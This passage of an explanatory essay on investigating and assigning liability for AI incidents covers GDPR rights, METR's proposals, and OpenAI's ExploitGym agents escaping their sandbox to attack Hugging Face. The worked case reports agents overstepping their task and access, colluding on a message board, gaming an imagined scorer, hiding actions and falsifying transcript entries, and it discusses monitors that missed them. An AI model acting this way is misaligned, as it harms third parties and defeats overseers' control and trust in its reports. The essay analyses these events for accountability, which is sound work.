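| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Its security team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
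| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

In its email, OpenAI said that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to a generic address. The government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until the briefing 12 days later. Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable.

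None of the three reporting laws would have covered the breach, since it injured nobody and fell well short of a catastrophe. If they had, and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, a report would have been due by 15 August in New York and by 27 August in California. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. To notice it sooner, the company would have needed better monitoring of its agents while they were running.

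The Australian side was slow too, taking nine days to pass the news from a shared inbox to the prime minister's office. A government could shorten that delay by naming one office to receive such notices around the clock, and a developer could call that office as well as sending an email.

### What people can ask about a decision

The reporting laws do not give victims an account of the harm. In the EU, the GDPR gives individuals some rights to an explanation when a decision about them relies on their personal data.

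Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. A company can make them only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles anyone subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved", normally within a month of asking.

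In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained in case C-203/22 what this information must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how the assessment worked, and it cited trade secrecy. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information Dun & Bradstreet provided suggested that the customer's credit was particularly good, so it did not explain the refusal.

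The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. The firm may be able to meet this requirement by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the customer may see.

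This is close to the but-for test. If the bank told the refused loan applicant only about her income, she could object that it had left out a principle it actually applied, because her address also changed the result. The words "actually applied" also exclude a plausible justification that a language model wrote afterwards.

The rejected job candidate has a harder case, because a personnel officer made the final decision and Article 22 covers only automated ones. A 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA may help her. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. She could argue the same about the software's ranking, since management encouraged the officer to use it for every case.

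She would not have to argue that point under Article 86 of the AI Act. It covers significant decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, even if a person made the final choice. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 depends on the same postponed classification of high-risk systems as Article 73, so she may be unable to rely on it before December 2027. The agency would also have to get the information from the software company.

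These rights concern decisions about individuals. They don't help the visitor whose ankle the floor scrubber broke, because the robot didn't make the kind of decision about her that these articles cover. The workshop has no rights under the GDPR because it is a business.

### What outside investigators need

A customer may be satisfied with knowing which facts changed a decision. After an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, investigators also want to know whether other agents would do the same and whether the developer's fix will work.

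The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a 2026 proposal by METR, an evaluation organisation. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents at major AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents tried to hide what they had done. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations.

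Investigators would first establish the scope of the misbehaviour: which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training by checking whether particular runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fix addresses this.

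METR says investigators must be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It also suggests ablation tests, which apply the but-for test to training: the developer trains another version of the model without part of the training data and checks whether the behaviour changes. Training another version is expensive, and only the developer is likely to have the data and computers for it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it proposes narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts.

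Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some outsiders standing access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

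People who are already inside a company when something goes wrong can look at evidence before it disappears and ask about problems the company hasn't yet recognised as incidents. They might have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI recording the Medicare breach and sending its email. Anthropic compares METR's staff to examiners who work inside a bank. This makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank can't choose its examiner or negotiate what the examiner may look at.

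When investigators agree on a scope with a company, it can exclude what a victim wants to know. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and responded to it. A narrow scope is acceptable in a study of how models behave, but such a study can't replace an inquiry into the company. Investigators would need a law to get access that the company has not agreed to.

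### Should an inquiry avoid blame?

Aviation separates finding causes from punishing people. Under the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and it must not apportion blame or liability. For lesser events, NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty from the regulator, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA collects the reports because it cannot revoke a pilot's licence.

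The argument for copying this is that the people who know most about a failure often have the most to lose. The engineer who noted the flaw in the payment agent's approval screen could explain a great deal, but might lose their job for doing so. The Commission seems aware of the problem. Its template for general-purpose models makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. Investigators who look for a culprit may also stop once they find one, and so blame a bookkeeper for a badly designed screen.

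Critics can reply that victims need the same evidence. The visitor with the broken ankle can't afford to hire her own engineers, and it would be strange if the public paid for an explanation that she could not use in court. AI companies also differ from pilots, who are on board when the plane crashes. A developer may bear very little of the harm its system does to strangers, so the threat of blame is one of the few reasons it has to be careful.

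Aviation also combines its protections with oversight by regulators, who license pilots, certify aircraft and can ground them, and by courts, which hear victims' claims. Most AI developers face no comparable regulator. If governments copied only aviation's confidentiality, AI companies could describe their failures in private and face no consequences, which would not be accountability under Bovens's definition.

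The critics are right that protection makes sense only where some other forum can still judge the company. But they overstate the conflict over evidence, because an inquiry can protect what people tell it and still release the facts. The US ban on using NTSB reports in lawsuits, for example, covers the agency's conclusions about probable cause but not its investigators' factual reports. Under a similar rule for AI, victims and prosecutors would get the logs, the model version and the test results, while staff interviews and the investigators' analysis would be protected. The engineer's note would remain available because it existed before the inquiry, but the engineer's later explanation of why nobody acted on it would be protected. As in aviation, these protections should not cover anyone who deliberately breaks the rules or destroys evidence.

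Australia has not separated the two purposes. ABC News reported that one inquiry would examine both whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why the country's security agencies had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI staff who know why the company took four weeks to send its email would be sensible to consult a lawyer before answering its questions. The inquiry can still use the logs to learn what the agent did, but may find it harder to learn why nobody told Services Australia sooner.

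## A worked case: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026

The attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face is a good case for working through cause, responsibility and liability in order, because the public has several accounts of what happened. These come from Hugging Face's records, an investigation by OpenAI, a report by outside researchers and a lawsuit by California. For most AI incidents, the public has only one company's account.

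### What the agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent was given a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and offline. Some of them got onto the internet and began to exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

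Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to examine the test agents' activity. They found login details for Hugging Face accounts among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these because of the intrusion. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

This match is strong evidence of which software carried out the attack, because the two companies kept their records independently. Hugging Face's records were also detailed enough for it to reconstruct more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

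### What the outside investigators found

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' conduct. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, most of them fragments of files.

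They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be highly persistent. Nearly all the others, and perhaps all of them, were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers can use.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but most of those that came across it joined in anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents refused and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

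The accounts differ on motive, meaning the purpose the agents gave in their reasoning and messages. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly looking for clues about how an automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the intended flaw, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would notice this and disqualify them.

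OpenAI says that looking up solutions online was a main motive for the attack, but that many agents continued it because of their assumption about the scorer. That assumption was wrong because the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the data, so the attack could not have improved any agent's result.

The difference matters for preventing another attack. If the agents mainly wanted answers, keeping the answers off the internet might have been enough to prevent this one, but it would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers and wanted to know how their work would be marked.

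### How far to trust the inquiry

OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine and agreed seven questions with them. These covered which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they hid what they did or worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. The investigators agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, or how OpenAI had investigated and responded.

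OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They also admit they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their findings. An investigator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

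The agents' transcripts were neither fully complete nor fully sound, in the terms used for the vase log. Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and at least 96, about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

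These problems affect some findings more than others. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly reliable, since a simple text search for agents that had used the board found 1,196 transcripts. Deciding what hundreds of agents were trying to achieve takes much more interpretation, so the finding about motive is less certain.

### Which conditions made the difference

The but-for test is not much use here if we apply it to one agent at a time, because about 700 attacking agents were sharing what they learned, and another could probably have replaced almost any of them. The test is more useful if we apply it to conditions that affected all the agents.

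One such condition was the number of tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so on average each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others. OpenAI and the outside investigators both conclude that such tasks pushed agents towards cheating. A rerun without them would test this conclusion better, but OpenAI stopped using the main model on 25 July, before the investigators arrived.

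Another condition was the lack of safeguards, some of which OpenAI had switched off to test what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. These experiments are close to a but-for test, although the result may not apply exactly to the model that led the attack.

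OpenAI had also not applied its monitoring of agents' reasoning to these tests. It says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and they had let a test continue after an alert on 27 June.

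The evidence about training comes only from OpenAI, which reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model. It found that complex forms of cheating and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents became more common as the run went on. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, and OpenAI says these rewards "may have contributed" to what the agents did in July. OpenAI is right to be cautious, because a trend during training does not show what would have happened without the rewards. To find out, OpenAI would have to train another version without them, as METR has proposed for such investigations.

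We therefore have a good explanation of what the agents did and a plausible one of why the model was inclined to do it, but we know very little about the decisions of the people in charge. OpenAI's technical report leaves those decisions to a separate review of how the company responds to such incidents. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports a related criticism from security advisers, who thought OpenAI had left open what standards, controls and governance the industry should adopt.

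### Who could have foreseen and prevented it

Moral responsibility requires control and knowledge, so it matters what OpenAI's staff saw before the attack and what they did about it. The dates in the table come from OpenAI.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team noticed an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Nobody made the significance clear to the leaders who handled the July incident |
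| 27 June | An alert led to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after an outage led to signs that an intruder had taken over an internal service | They took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew of |
| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
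| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | They stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI clearly had control, since it chose the test and the safeguards and could stop the agents at any time. The decision on 27 June looks the worst in hindsight, but the restart on 7 July is more closely connected to the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from tests that began after the restart, so stopping the June test would have prevented the attack only if it had also led OpenAI to delay or change the later tests.

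People disagree more about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. OpenAI calls it the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", saying that it had tested the agents' isolation and that they got out by exploiting flaws nobody knew about. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

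The published facts favour the critics on this point. It was enough to foresee that agents might leave their test environment and misuse other systems, without predicting that they would choose Hugging Face or how they would get in. By 5 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents on the internet without permission and signs of a takeover inside the company's own network. OpenAI's best reason for running the test without some safeguards was that those safeguards would hide the models' abilities, but a monitor that only watches the agents would not have hidden them.

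OpenAI's position is stronger as a defence of particular employees. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know eight days later that the board existed. Different people knew different things, which is an example of the problem of many hands.

The on-call staff risk becoming a moral crumple zone because their decision is the easiest to point to. Blaming them would be fair only if they knew when they had to stop a test and had the authority to do so. OpenAI now promises clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests the old rules were not clear enough. On the evidence so far, OpenAI is responsible as a company, but it is too early to blame any individual.

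OpenAI comes close to conceding the first point. Its technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary it published on the same day says they "should have". The summary's wording goes further because it implies that OpenAI fell short of a standard, not only that it could have acted sooner.

### What California claims

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He alleges OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure testing while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

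The complaint also concerns how OpenAI responded when required to give an account. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

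If OpenAI did refuse, the state has lost access to evidence it cannot get elsewhere. State attorneys general had anticipated this problem. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, lists materials for OpenAI to preserve, including everything about earlier intrusions by its agents.

### Why the suit needs a different explanation

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have to explain one event and quantify its losses. Evidence that OpenAI would have stopped the agents in time with working monitors would greatly help Hugging Face's case.

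California is suing OpenAI over how it runs its business, partly under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people. The state can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, using the company's policies, its records of which tests it monitored, and its staff's messages. The state does not have to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, or prove that anyone lost money because of a false promise.

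Bonta also claims that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with public rights. Causation matters more for this claim, but the court would ask whether OpenAI's way of testing creates a danger that a court order should end. The other 80 or so incidents are therefore central to California's case, while in a claim by Hugging Face they would mainly help to show that OpenAI had been warned.

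The remedies differ too. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants an order against unfair practices, the return of money people lost because of them, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000. California courts have sometimes counted one violation per person misled, which could produce a far larger total. To have money returned, the state would have to trace losses to OpenAI's practices, so that part of the case is closer to a damages claim.

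Four nonprofits brought a separate case under the same law on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, and seeks only a court order. The nonprofits do not have to calculate the harm in money. Unlike the state, however, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

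OpenAI replies that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint about being singled out has some merit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during tests, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI was unusually careless. But a whole industry can fall below a reasonable standard, and what other companies did does not affect whether OpenAI's own promises were true. The reports OpenAI published also do not answer the allegation that it withheld information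 about other incidents.

On 22 November, Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case was six days old and its allegations were untested.

### The evidence on each question

OpenAI holds most of the evidence on all three questions, including nearly everything that is still missing.

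| Question | Evidence available | Who holds it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the attack? | The agents' transcripts and messages, Hugging Face's records, and the reports by OpenAI and the outside investigators | OpenAI has the transcripts, messages, training records and main model. Hugging Face has its own logs. | Reruns of the main model, an outside study of its training, and the lost or falsified entries |
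| Who is responsible? | The dates of the warnings, and OpenAI's admission that some should have triggered an earlier response | OpenAI has the staff messages, internal rules and incident records | Why staff let the June test continue, who approved the restart on 7 July, and why the monitors did not cover these tests |
| Who is liable? | OpenAI's public promises, its published reports and California's complaint | OpenAI has the records of its practices and other incidents. The attorney general has its answers to the subpoenas. Hugging Face knows its own losses. | Details of the 80 or more alleged incidents, proof of the state's claims, and a court's judgment on them |
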